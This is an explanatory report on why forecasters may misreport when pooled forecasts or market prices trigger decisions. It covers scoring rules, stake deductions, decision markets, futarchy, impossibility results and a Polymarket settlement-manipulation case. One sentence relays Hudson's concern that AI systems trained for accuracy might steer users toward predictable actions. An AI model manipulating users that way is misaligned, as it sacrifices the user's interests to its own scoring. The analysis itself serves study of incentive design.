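# Manipulation incentives when pooled forecasts trigger policy or investment decisions

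## What changes when a forecast decides what is done?

A *pooled forecast* combines many forecasters' reports about the same event into one number, such as the chance that a candidate wins an election or that a factory opens by June. Most pooled forecasts inform people without committing them to an action, but sometimes an organisation decides in advance what it will do if the number passes a certain level. Its forecasters then influence what it does, so a forecaster who prefers one action, or who will earn more if the organisation takes it, may do better by reporting something they do not believe.

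A company board has a software project due in December. Five engineers each estimate the chance that the project will ship on time if it continues. The board has announced that it will cancel the project if the average falls below 50%. The engineers report 70%, 60%, 55%, 50% and 45%. The average is 56%, so the project continues. But suppose the engineer whose true estimate is 70% would rather work on something else. If she reports 35%, the average drops to 49% and the board cancels the project.

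The board's announcement is a *trigger*, a rule fixed in advance that an action follows when the pooled forecast crosses a stated threshold. The board is the *decision maker*, the person or body that acts on the forecast. A trigger is a simple case of a *decision rule*, which is any function from forecasts to actions. The board's rule is deterministic because the forecasts fully determine the action. Under a randomised rule, they determine only the probability of each action. A board could, for instance, follow the forecast with 95% probability and otherwise do the opposite. Such a rule has *full support*, meaning that every available action always has some chance of being taken. Full support matters a good deal for honest forecasting, although it means the board may cancel a promising project at random.

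### Pooling by averaging and by trading

With a plain average of five reports, each engineer has a fifth of the weight, so a lie of 35 points moves the result by seven. Averaging is easy to explain, but no formula for combining opinions is beyond dispute. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) lists three conditions that one might want a formula to meet. First, if every forecaster treats two events as independent, the pooled forecast should too. Second, the result should be the same whether the forecasters learn a piece of news before or after pooling. Third, it should be the same whether someone drops an irrelevant variable before or after pooling. Any two of these conditions force the pooled forecast to equal a single forecaster's opinion.

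Trading is the main alternative. The company issues a contract that pays $1 if the project ships on time, and the engineers buy and sell it. If the price is 56 cents, an engineer who thinks the probability is 70% expects to gain 14 cents on each contract she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Observers treat the price at which trading settles as the pooled probability. Each person's influence depends on how much they stake, so confident people and rich people count for more.

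Prediction markets have a respectable record of accuracy. Hanson cites a comparison in which the Iowa Electronic Market, a small exchange for election bets, came closer than major opinion polls 451 times out of 596. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales in six cases out of eight. Public markets have since grown, and the combined monthly volume on the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, reached about $24 billion by April 2026, according to Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. But the Iowa market's prices don't decide who becomes president, and accuracy where a price triggers nothing is weak evidence of how accurate the price would be if it triggered a decision.

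### Paying for accuracy

Suppose for now that the board only wants to know what an engineer thinks and will not act on her forecast. It will pay her in December according to how accurate the forecast was. How should it set the payment?

Paying a forecaster $1,000 times the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred rewards exaggeration. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, she expects 0.7 × $700 + 0.3 × $300 = $580. If she reports 100%, she expects 0.7 × $1,000 = $700.

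The meteorologist Glenn Brier found a better formula in 1950. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set it out, the quadratic or Brier score is a penalty of (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An engineer who believes 70% and reports r expects a penalty of

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

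Her report can't change the 0.21, which reflects her real uncertainty about December. The other term is zero when r is 0.7 and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If the board pays $1,000 times one minus the penalty, an honest report earns her $790 on average, while a report of 50% or 90% earns $750 and one of 100% earns $700. The same algebra works for any belief q, with q in place of 0.7 and q(1 − q) in place of 0.21.

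Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster who cares only about the payment can't expect to earn more than by reporting their true probability. The rule is strictly proper if they expect to earn less from any other report. A flat fee of $5 is proper, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, but it gives nobody a reason to be accurate. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

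The guarantee depends on two assumptions, both of which held when the board listened to forecasts without acting on them. The first is that the forecaster is *disinterested*, meaning that she cares only about the payment for her forecast and not about which action the decision maker takes. The second is that her report does not affect what the board will score.

A scoring rule still leaves the board with five separate numbers. An ordinary market combines forecasts into one number, but it can fail when only one person has information. If one engineer knows something and her colleagues know they don't, they will refuse to bet against her, and the market will never reveal what she knows. Hanson designed the *market scoring rule* to deal with both problems. It is an automated market with one current forecast, which anyone may change at any time. Each forecaster receives the score of their own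 report minus the score of the report before it, so forecasters are paid for improving on the last forecast.

Suppose the current forecast is 50% and the engineer moves it to 70%. If the project ships on time, the quadratic penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and at the board's rate she earns $160. If the project is late, the penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.49 and she owes $240. Since she believes the chance of shipping on time is 70%, she expects to gain 0.7 × $160 − 0.3 × $240 = $40. She cannot change the report that came before hers, so she does best by reporting her true belief, as she would under the plain scoring rule. She must deposit money beforehand to cover a possible loss.

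Payments for intermediate reports cancel out in the total, so the board pays only for the difference between the opening forecast and the final one. In this example, that payment cannot exceed $250, however many people take part. Later theoretical work relies heavily on this format for that reason. However, the format ensures an incentive for honesty only when each report is considered on its own. Chen, Kash and colleagues note in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a forecaster who plans to return may first mislead the others and then collect for correcting the error. This incentive exists whether or not anyone acts on the final forecast, so it is separate from the problems a trigger creates.

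### Conditional markets, decision markets and futarchy

If the board cancels the project, a bet on on-time delivery can't be settled, because there will be no delivery date. The usual solution is a *conditional market*, a market on an outcome given a certain action. An engineer pays 56 cents for a contract that returns $1 if the project continues and ships on time, and nothing if it continues and ships late. If the board cancels, the organiser voids the market and returns all stakes, including her 56 cents. To a first approximation, she can therefore ignore the chance of cancellation and consider only how likely the project is to ship on time if it continues.

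Hanson's *Policy Markets*, a web page from April 1996, showed how to get the same effect without refunds. A trader splits a dollar into two assets, one worth $1 if the project continues and one worth $1 if the board cancels it. She keeps the cancellation asset and trades the other for assets worth $1 only if the project continues *and* ships on time. She gets her dollar back if the board cancels the project, and otherwise has a bet on timing alone. The exchange rate between the "continues and ships on time" asset and the "continues" asset is the conditional probability that the project ships on time if it continues.

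Hanson's example was a pair of markets in bets on the United States going to war. Bets in one market would be void if Bill Clinton lost the coming election, and bets in the other would be void if he won. Voters could see from the difference between the two prices whether traders expected his re-election to make war more or less likely. The Iowa exchange ran something close to this for the same election. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, describe its markets on each party's share of the presidential vote, conditional on which candidate the Republicans nominated, and argue that a party could use such prices when choosing its candidate.

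A set of conditional markets, one for each available action, becomes a *decision market* when someone uses the prices to choose the action. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) treats a decision market as having two parts, the conditional markets and the decision rule. The markets must forecast an outcome that can be measured whichever action is chosen. A choice between continuing and cancelling a project could use the company's share price, but not on-time delivery, because a cancelled project has no delivery date. One example in *Conditional Markets*, a set of Hanson's lecture slides, is a firm that compares its expected stock price if it dismisses its chief executive with the expected price if it keeps them.

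Hanson named the idea in a 1999 article, "Decision Markets", and in a talk of the same title (1999) he proposed markets on quantities such as the crime rate given gun control. He soon extended it to a whole system of government, which he called *futarchy*. In his manifesto, *Futarchy*, voters and their representatives define a measure of national welfare, which officials calculate after the fact. Speculators bet on that measure conditional on adopting a proposed policy and conditional on rejecting it. If the market clearly shows higher expected welfare with the policy, the policy becomes law. His slogan was "vote values, but bet beliefs". Thirty years after first posting the idea, Hanson wrote in *My Best Idea* (2026) that organisations had begun to try it only in the last few years.

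### Where acting on forecasts goes wrong

The board's engineer, who wanted the project cancelled, had a *stake in the decision*, meaning something to gain or lose from the action itself, apart from any payment for accuracy. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives a clear example. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain exceeds a threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor's decision doesn't affect whether it rains, so she can always score the forecast. The only problem is the forecaster's stake, which a proper scoring rule doesn't take into account. Hanson raises the concern in his slides that "Decision gains might outweigh trade losses", so that an interested party could in effect buy the decision.

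Chen and colleagues study a manager who must hire one of two developers and runs a conditional market on whether each would finish a project on time. Once she hires one, the market on the other is void, because nobody can learn how that developer would have done. A forecaster with useful knowledge about only one developer can profit from it only if that developer is hired, and so has a reason to understate the other's chances. The payment scheme creates this motive, so it can tempt even a forecaster who does not care who is hired.

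The board faces both problems if it cancels the project when the average forecast falls below 50%. The engineers may care whether the project is cancelled, and an engineer who pushes the average below that threshold also ensures that the forecast can't be checked against a delivery date.

Forecasts can also mislead when nobody is dishonest. A conditional price reflects the outcome expected if an action is chosen. This may differ from the outcome the action would cause, because the decision maker may choose the action only in favourable circumstances. The difference is called *selection bias*. For example, if the board will continue the project only after a successful prototype test, then bets that stand only if the project continues are partly bets on the test. According to Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the danger arises when information arrives after prices form but before the decision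 is made.

An action can also change the event that people forecast. Suppose the engineers give a 70% chance of late delivery, and the board responds by hiring ten more programmers, who get the work done by December. The forecast may have been sound when the engineers made it, but it will score badly. An engineer who foresees the board's response has to decide whether her forecast should account for the hiring that her warning will prompt.

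Here, *manipulation* means reporting or trading against one's own belief in order to change the decision. An engineer who bets on late delivery could cheat in other ways, by working slowly, which alters the outcome, or by falsifying the delivery record, which alters the data used to settle the bet. Shi and colleagues (2009), in work that Chen and colleagues summarise, studied forecasters who can affect the outcome and looked for scoring rules that would lead them to take only helpful actions.

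Tampering with the settlement of bets is also a problem. Dai and colleagues studied Polymarket contracts that paid out based on whether the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute window. Large orders for Bitcoin itself arrived in the last ten seconds, moved the price, and partly reversed afterwards. A side with a 90–100% chance just before the close lost about 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time when a large late push went against it. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, which made $8.2 million in two months. The pattern largely disappeared after Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price in August 2026. From mid-August, that average covered the final sixty seconds.

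No decision depended on those Bitcoin contracts. Anyone who holds a bet may want to tamper with its outcome, even if nobody else is watching the price, and the natural remedies are better measurement and tighter control over who can affect the result. This report is about a different incentive, misreporting a forecast to change a decision. Forecasters can gain from this only because a decision maker has promised to act on the forecast, so the remedies have to come from the payment scheme, the decision rule or the choice of forecasters.

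## How much does a forecaster who cares about the decision gain by lying?

Lying may bring about the action that a forecaster with a stake in the decision wants, but it lowers the payment she can expect for accuracy. Under the quadratic score, a lie of size d adds d² to her expected penalty. If the decision maker pays k dollars times one minus the penalty, the lie costs the forecaster kd² on average. With k at $1,000, a lie of one percentage point costs $0.10, a lie of 10 points costs $10 and a lie of 20 points costs $40.

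A small lie therefore barely lowers the forecaster's expected payment. The same is true of any smooth proper scoring rule, because expected payment is highest at the honest report, where its curve is flat.

### Crossing a threshold

Suppose the mayor who moves her ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain looks likely averages the reports of ten forecasters, and rents the hall if the average is 30% or more. If they all report honestly, the average is 28%. One forecaster is related to the hall's owner and wants to raise the average by two points so that the mayor rents it. Because her report has a tenth of the weight, the forecaster must raise it by 20 points, which costs her $40. She gains by lying if the booking is worth more than $40 to her.

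If the honest average of n forecasts is g short of the trigger, a forecaster lying alone has to raise her report by ng, which costs her kn²g². Doubling the pool to twenty forecasters quadruples the cost to $160. If she believes the chance of rain is 28%, she can raise her report by at most 72 points, so she can't reach the trigger alone in a pool of more than 36.

A large pool gives much less protection when several forecasters want the same outcome. If two want the hall, each needs to add only 10 points and loses $10. If all ten want it, each adds two points and loses 40 cents, for a total of $4, compared with $40 for one forecaster acting alone. They don't have to conspire, but each has to expect the others to lie too.

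The gain from lying also depends on how far the honest average is from the trigger. If the honest average were 15%, a lone forecaster would have to add 150 points to her forecast, which is impossible. Most forecasts are too far from the threshold for one person to change the decision, so the temptation to lie arises only in close calls. In practice she also has to guess what the other nine will report. The more uncertain she is about their reports, the more the threshold resembles a gradual response from her point of view, with each extra point making the hall slightly more likely.

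### Responding in proportion

Some decision makers really do respond gradually. Imagine a city that buys no sandbags if the forecast chance of a very wet winter is 10% or less, a full stock if it is 50% or more, and a proportionate share in between. The response rises over a range of width w = 0.4. A forecaster who would earn B from the full order gains Bd/(nw) from a lie of size d, because the lie moves the average by d/n and the order by d/(nw). Her gain rises in proportion to the lie while her cost rises with its square, and the difference is greatest at

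d = B/(2knw).

With B = $1,000, k = $1,000 and ten forecasters, a forecaster who wants a larger order gains most by reporting 12.5 points too high. The lie brings her about $31 and costs her about $16. It raises the average by 1.25 points, and the city overbuys by about 3% of the full stock. If all ten have the same stake, the average rises by 12.5 points and the city overbuys by 31% of the full stock. If five want a larger order and the other five have an equal stake in a smaller one, the lies cancel out.

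Every forecaster with a stake lies at least slightly under this rule. A forecaster with $30 at stake would not pay $40 to push the mayor over her threshold, but here she would shade her sandbag forecast by about a third of a point. No single lie does much damage, however. A two-point error in the average can reverse the mayor's decision, but it changes the city's order by only 5% of the full stock. The best lie grows as w shrinks, so narrowing the range brings back the problem of the threshold.

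By the same formula, adding forecasters helps if each newcomer receives the same payment scale. One liar's effect on the average is then inversely proportional to the square of the pool size, and the effect of a bias that everyone shares is inversely proportional to the pool size. But if the city divides a fixed budget K equally among the forecasters, then k = K/n and the best lie is B/(2Kw), however many there are. If they all lean the same way, the average of a thousand forecasts will be as far off as the average of ten. The city would do better to recruit people with opposing interests or no stake in the decision.

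A city that knew everyone's stake could subtract 12.5 points from the average. The correction would not change anyone's behaviour, because one more point of exaggeration would still add the same number of sandbags. The mayor can't make such a correction when there is a 30% threshold. A lone forecaster with $40 at stake would report exactly 30% whether she believed 11% or 29%, and nobody could tell from the report which she believed.

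### Cancelling the stake

Boutilier corrects the payment rather than the reports. Suppose the mayor consults only the owner's relative, who gains $200 if the mayor rents the hall. The relative believes the chance of rain is 28%, and reporting that honestly earns her $798.40 on average. Reporting 30% would reduce that by 40 cents but get the hall rented, which brings her the $200. Under Boutilier's scheme, the mayor pays the usual score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the action taken, so she deducts $200 if she rents the hall and nothing if she uses the park. Including the relative's private gain, reporting 30% is now worth $798.00 to her on average, and reporting 28% is worth $798.40.

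The general rule is

payment = proper score − the forecaster's own benefit from the action taken.

The forecaster's benefit from the decision cancels the amount deducted from her payment, leaving only the proper score, so she reports what she believes. This still works if the benefit depends on the outcome as well as the action, as it would if the owner tipped her more for a booking on a wet day. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty her best policy, whatever she believes, has this form, so the decision maker can't design such a rule without knowing her stake.

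The mayor may also have trouble getting the forecaster to take part. A forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway may prefer to say nothing and collect her $200. She will always have reason to take part only if her total from honest reporting is at least as large as her benefit from her favourite action, whatever she believes about the weather. The ordinary score meets this condition for a $200 stake, because honest reporting never has an expected value below $750. If the stake were $5,000, the mayor would in effect have to buy it out by adding a flat $4,250 to every payment. The forecaster's expected payment would then be a little over $5,000 if the ceremony stayed in the park and at most $250 if it moved to the hall. Boutilier concludes that a decision maker should look for experts whose interests match her own, experts whose stakes are small compared with hers, or experts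 such as employees whom she can require to make a forecast.

The forecaster doesn't need to know the decision rule, because the mayor can announce the score and promise to deduct the right amount for whatever she decides. The mayor could instead keep her threshold secret and pay an ordinary score. According to Boutilier, this weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, since a forecaster whose belief is close to the threshold will still lie if she has a good guess about where it is.

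### When the decision maker knows the stake only roughly

The mayor is unlikely to know the exact stake. Suppose that for each action and outcome she can place the forecaster's benefit within a range of width δ, and she deducts an amount within that range. Boutilier shows that the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. The gain is largest when the mayor deducts too little for the action the forecaster wants and too much for the other one. If she always picks the same point in each range, such as the bottom or the middle, the limit falls to δ.

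Because a forecaster's gain from lying is limited, so is the distance between her report and her honest forecast. With k at $1,000 and δ at $5, she can gain at most $10, so she won't tell a lie that costs her more than that, and her report stays within 10 points of her honest forecast. If the mayor sets her deductions consistently, the limit is about 7 points. Paying four times as much for accuracy halves both distances.

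The mayor's own loss is also limited, because a lie hurts her only if it changes her decision, and near the threshold the two actions have almost the same expected cost. Suppose the hall costs $3,000 and rain in the park would cost her $10,000, so she set the threshold at 30%. If the true belief is 20%, the park has an expected cost of $2,000, and a lie that makes her choose the hall costs her an expected $1,000. That is the most she can expect to lose from a lie of 10 points or less.

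That is still a bad deal, because a $10 error in estimating the forecaster's interests can cost the mayor $1,000. Boutilier suggests using a scoring rule that penalises lies heavily near the threshold, especially where the two actions differ sharply in value, and spending less elsewhere.

The scheme costs more in a market, where forecasters with stakes may prefer to stay out and accept the current decision. Boutilier finds that the organiser has to subsidise them, even if they all have identical interests, and that the subsidy grows in proportion to their number.

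### Traders who know about one another's interests

One advantage of a market over an average is that later traders can take an earlier trader's motives into account. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies a vaccine maker, Alice, who trades in a market on how severe the flu season will be. The public health agency will base its vaccine purchase on the final price. Alice trades first, followed by Bob, who has his own information and no stake in the agency's decision. The market uses the logarithmic score.

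In their numerical example, Alice puts the probability at 64% if her private information points to a bad season and 54% if it doesn't. Reporting 64% when she believes 54% lowers her expected score by 0.021. If Bob believes her, the final price rises by 0.1 on average, and her outside profit rises by the same amount. Honest reporting therefore can't last, because Alice would gain by lying if Bob trusted her reports.

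But if Bob knows exactly what Alice stands to gain, she can still convince him when she really has evidence of a bad season, by reporting much more than 64%. In the example, she would expect to lose 0.1 by reporting about 75% if she believed 54%, as much as she would gain by fooling him, but only about 0.03 if she believed 64%. Bob can therefore infer that someone who reports 75% believes 64%, and he corrects the price accordingly. Chen, Gao and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers take degrees that others would not find worthwhile, simply to prove their ability.

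So the final price can be right even though Alice's report is deliberately wrong, but this doesn't always hold. The same game has other equilibria in which Alice makes the same report whatever she knows, so her information is lost. For some combinations of beliefs and stakes, no exaggeration is convincing. And if Bob is unsure whether Alice has a stake at all, a large enough stake makes full disclosure impossible. With a stake and weak evidence, Alice can report 64%, just as a disinterested trader with strong evidence would. This is a good reason to make forecasters declare their interests, even if nobody adjusts their pay. Declaring interests doesn't help with a simple average, because no later trader interprets the reports.

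The outside interest may be a position in another market. Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami analysed this case in 2010, and Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Moller (2010), in *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives*, explain the model. Alice trades in one market while Bob watches. Bob then trades in a second market on a related event, and Alice trades there after him. An honest trade in the first market reveals information that she could have profited from in the second. In one example, Alice and Bob each hold half the information needed to identify the true state among four equally likely ones. If Alice has kept her half secret, Bob can raise the probability of the true state only from a quarter to a half, and she earns the rest of the reward by raising it to one. If she has already revealed her half, Bob raises the probability to one himself and she earns nothing.

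Dimitrov and Sami define a *limiting ratio*, the largest ratio of second-market to first-market rewards at which Alice has no reason to be dishonest. Above that ratio, her trades in the first market obscure what she knows. The second market still ends up with all the information, but by then someone may have acted on the first market's price.

Employees can have a different kind of outside interest because they often work on the projects they forecast. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, model two colleagues who choose each week how hard to work and then trade on whether their project will succeed. Managers worry that such a market will tempt people to slack off and bet on failure. Di and colleagues find that if hard work carries a large enough net reward or net cost, the employees work as they would have without the market and report honestly.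 If effort makes no difference to them, they may bluff. The finding is reassuring about sabotage but has limited relevance to triggers, because nobody in the model acts on the forecast. Di and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes the employees are indifferent to risk and learn from each other in a simplified way.

### Stakes that are private or very large

Boutilier's deductions and Bob's inferences both depend on knowing the forecaster's stake, and a decision maker can't learn it simply by asking. A forecaster who wants the hall would understate her interest so that the mayor deducted too little. Boutilier mentions preliminary results with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that no payment scheme can generally elicit both honest forecasts and honest statements of interest if the decision maker then takes the action that looks best. Peer prediction, which scores forecasters against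 one another's reports instead of the outcome, isn't an obvious solution either. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) reports finding no peer prediction model that handles outside interests.

Some forecasters don't care about the payment. Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2014) describes a market on how often other researchers will cite a paper by an assistant professor awaiting a tenure decision. She would pay more than a dollar for a contract that can never return more than a dollar if buying it helped her keep her job. The other trader ignores her if he knows who she is, but if he suspects nothing, she does best by imitating someone with the most favourable information possible. Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far anyone can move the price in one round. In their simulations, honest traders usually reach the price they believe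 in and stop while the manipulator is still pushing, so the organiser can close the market when they stop.

A forecaster's stake in the decision can be much larger than the reward for accuracy, even when everyone cares about money. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) observe that election markets are so small that manipulating them is cheap compared with what a national campaign spends. In the example of the mayor's threshold, she would have to raise k from $1,000 to $25 million to deter one of her ten forecasters from telling a 20-point lie for a $1 million contract, and she would have to offer payments on that scale to every forecaster who might have a stake. Buying out the stake under Boutilier's scheme would cost closer to $1 million, provided she knew which forecaster had it.

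## Why can a forecaster with no stake in the decision still gain by lying?

A television network has one free slot and two new shows, a drama and a quiz. It asks an expert how likely each is to draw ten million viewers, and it will air the show with the higher forecast. She doesn't care which one airs, and the network pays her by a proper scoring rule, so she lacks the motives of the mayor's forecaster. But the network will see the ratings of only the show it airs, and her forecasts determine which show that is. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) uses a choice like this to explain the problem, which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010).

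### Forecasts that nobody can check

Othman and Sandholm gave a short proof that under a deterministic decision rule, no payment scheme can strictly reward honesty about every action. Ruth thinks the drama has a 60% chance and the quiz 30%. Sam agrees about the drama but gives the quiz only 20%. If either of them reports honestly, the network airs the drama. If Ruth copies Sam's report, the network still airs the drama, which she still thinks has a 60% chance, so she expects the same payment Sam expects from reporting honestly. A scheme that strictly rewards her honesty must therefore give her a higher expected payment for her own report than Sam expects for his. But Sam could also copy Ruth, so the scheme would have to give him a higher expected payment than hers, which is a contradiction.

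The result holds for any payment formula, even one that uses the forecast for the quiz. The argument requires only that the decision stay the same when the forecast for the rejected action changes slightly. Chen and colleagues extended the result to every decision market without full support, meaning any market where some action has no chance of being chosen. Strict honesty about every action therefore requires a partly random decision.

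On its own, this result is fairly harmless. The network loses nothing if Ruth gives the quiz 20% instead of 30%, because it airs the better show either way. A false forecast about one show does damage when it leads the network to air the other.

### Steering towards the predictable action

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the better action has a 50% chance of success and the worse one 25%. Suppose these are the drama and the quiz, and the network pays Ruth one plus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she is honest, the network airs the drama. But she could report 20% for the drama and an honest 25% for the quiz, as in the version of the example told by Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*. The network would then air the quiz. With natural logarithms, her expected payments are

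honest: 1 + 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.31

steering: 1 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ 0.44.

Othman and Sandholm give the same sums in base-10 logarithms, as about 0.7 and 0.756. Ruth gains by getting the network to air the quiz, which is half as likely to succeed as the other show. Her track record won't reveal her lie, because the network can check only her 25% forecast for the quiz, which was honest.

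The quadratic score has the same fault. If the network pays $1,000 times one minus the penalty, an honest forecast earns $750 on average for a show with a 50% chance, $812.50 for one with a 25% chance and about $990 for one with a 1% chance. Ruth earns most from shows whose outcome she can predict confidently, and she earns as much from a near-certain flop as from a near-certain hit. Hudson worries that AI systems trained to predict accurately could likewise learn to push their users towards predictable actions.

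### Adding a prize for success

The network doesn't much care what Ruth says about the show it rejects, so Othman and Sandholm proposed a weaker standard. A payment scheme is *quasi-strictly proper* if the expert never does better by lying, and always does worse by misreporting the chances of the action the decision maker takes. Chen and Kash fixed a small flaw in how the original definition handled ties. If both shows have a 50% chance, Ruth can report 40% for one of them without lowering her expected payment, and the repaired definition allows this.

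When the network airs the show with the higher forecast, a score meets this standard only if Ruth's expected pay for an honest forecast rises with the show's chance of success. Otherwise she would sometimes prefer the worse show. Symmetric scores, such as the quadratic and logarithmic scores, can't do this because they treat success and failure alike. Under these scores, an honest forecast earns Ruth as much on average for a show with a 25% chance of success as for one with a 75% chance.

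Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric rule that works. If r is the forecast for the show that airs, the expert receives

2r − r² if it succeeds, and −r² if it fails.

This is the same as paying 1 for a success and deducting the ordinary quadratic penalty. An honest expert who gives the show a chance p expects p − p(1 − p) = p². At $1,000 a unit, Ruth now expects $250 if the network airs the drama and $62.50 if it airs the quiz, so she wants the drama on air too. If she exaggerated the quiz's chances to 51%, she would expect to lose about $5. The network can add a flat fee to keep her payments positive without changing these comparisons.

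The prize has to be large. Suppose the network offered only $500 for a success on top of the usual $1,000 × (1 − penalty). Ruth would expect $960 from a show with a 40% chance of success and $1,000 from one that was certain to fail, so she would still steer towards the flop.

The network also has to say in advance which outcome it wants. That is easy with ratings, but Hudson argues that symmetric scores are valuable because the decision maker need not spell out its preferences over every outcome. Later accounts sometimes omit the restriction to symmetric scores. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) summarises the 2010 paper as showing that a decision maker can't use one expert's predictions to take the best action deterministically, which is true of symmetric scores but not of the rule above. The 2026 paper extends the problem to what an expert leaves out, showing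 that no scoring rule can reliably get a single expert to supply the simplest set of outcomes that contains everything relevant to the decision. Such a rule would have to give the highest score to the crudest description whenever it was adequate, and the decision maker could not tell when it wasn't.

### What a fixed threshold does to the rule

The asymmetric rule suits a network that picks the show with the higher forecast. According to Chen and Kash's summary, Othman and Sandholm found that a deterministic decision rule can have a quasi-strictly proper score only if its decision changes where the two probabilities are equal. Many triggers don't meet this condition. Suppose the network airs the drama if its forecast is at least 50% and otherwise airs the quiz, whatever the quiz's forecast. Ruth thinks the drama has a 40% chance and the quiz 10%. If she reports honestly, the quiz airs and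 she expects $10. If she reports 50% for the drama, it airs and she expects $150. Her lie happens to help the network here, but the network no longer gets her true forecast.

The board that cancels its software project if the forecast is below 50% has a different problem, because a cancelled project leaves no outcome to score. Suppose it consults one engineer and pays her the ordinary quadratic score if the project continues and nothing if it doesn't. If she believes the chance of on-time delivery is 20% and says so, the board cancels the project and she gets nothing. If she reports 50%, the project continues and she receives $750 whether or not it ships on time, so she has a reason to keep a project going even when she expects it to be late.

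The board can fix this by paying a flat $750 for a cancellation. The engineer then has no reason to exaggerate when her belief is below 50%, because the most she can expect from keeping the project alive is also $750, and when her belief is above 50%, she expects more than that from an honest forecast. A fee of $751 would make her strictly prefer honesty at any belief below 50%, but it would also tempt her to get the project cancelled when she believed its chance of success was between 50% and about 53%. For a threshold below 50%, the board would also need the prize for success.

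### Why the prize stops working in a market

A market scoring rule pays only for improvement on the previous report, so the prize for success, which is part of both scores, cancels. If an action has a true chance p and a forecaster moves its price from a to r, she expects to gain

$1,000 × [(a − p)² − (r − p)²]

if the decision maker takes that action, and nothing if the decision maker takes another one. She therefore wants the decision maker to take the action whose price she can improve most, however bad the action is.

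In Chen and colleagues' example of the manager hiring a developer, the market forecast is a 60% chance that developer A finishes on time and an 80% chance that developer B does. A forecaster agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she reports both beliefs, the manager hires B, the organiser voids the market on A, and she earns nothing. If she raises A to 70% and lowers B to 69%, the manager hires A and she expects to earn $10. She loses nothing on her false report about B because the organiser voids that market.

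A forecaster with bad news about an option can face the same temptation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen and colleagues, describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. A forecaster agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind and pays her nothing. If she is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar, and she expects to earn about $111 for correctly warning that solar would probably lose money.

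Monroe and Waggoner (2024) point out in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* that forecasters who also vote on the decision may misstate their preferences to favour the alternative on which their information will earn them the most.

### An error that later traders leave alone

The forecaster who talked down developer B risked losing money. Anyone who traded after her and knew that B's true chance was 80% could raise the price from 69% to 80%, get B hired and expect to earn $12.10, and she would lose the same amount on average. Talking down the better action is therefore safe only for someone who expects to trade last.

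Othman and Sandholm found a lie that is much harder to undo. Suppose B's true chance is 80% and A's is 75%, and the market prices B at 80% and A at 20%. A forecaster who knows both true chances would earn nothing by correcting A's price to 75%, because the manager would hire B and the organiser would void the market on A. If she raises A's price to 81%, the manager hires A. Moving the price from 20% to the truth is worth $302.50, and overshooting by six points costs her $3.60, so she expects to gain $298.90. Othman and Sandholm put the gain at about 0.15, which corresponds to paying half the reduction in the quadratic penalty. Chen and Kash call the manipulation safe because the forecaster loses nothing if the manager hires B anyway.

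A later trader with the same information has no reason to correct this, because the usual profit from correcting a price disappears once the correction changes the decision. If she lowers A from 81% to 75%, the manager hires B, the organiser voids her trade, and she earns nothing. B's price is already correct, so she can't profit there either. She could make about a dollar by lowering A's price to just above 80%, but the manager would still hire the worse developer.

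Chen and Kash suggest that a trader with slightly different beliefs might move the prices. Suppose she believes B's chance is 79% and A's is 74%. She has a reason to trade, but not necessarily to report truthfully. Assume nobody trades after her. If she reports both beliefs, the manager hires B and she expects to earn 10 cents for lowering B's price by a point. If she instead lowers B to 79% and A to just above that, the manager hires A and she expects to earn about $2.40. Her trades may therefore change the prices without changing who is hired.

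Chen and Kash also observe that the problem would disappear if traders trusted the market enough. A trader who is sure that the final prices will be right whatever she does takes the decision as given, so an ordinary proper score makes honesty her best policy. But this confidence is hardest to justify near the close, when the remaining traders can still change the decision and have little reason to expect anyone to correct them.

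### How far pricing rules can limit the damage

Othman and Sandholm proved that every market scoring rule is open to this kind of overpricing when the decision maker takes the action with the highest price. Suppose the market underprices the worse of two actions, and that action is only slightly worse than the other. If a trader raises its price to its true chance of success, the better action is still taken and her correction earns nothing. If she raises the price slightly further, past that of the better action, the worse action is taken and she earns a definite amount for the correction. The exaggeration reduces her expected payment only slightly, because expected payment is nearly flat around an honest report.

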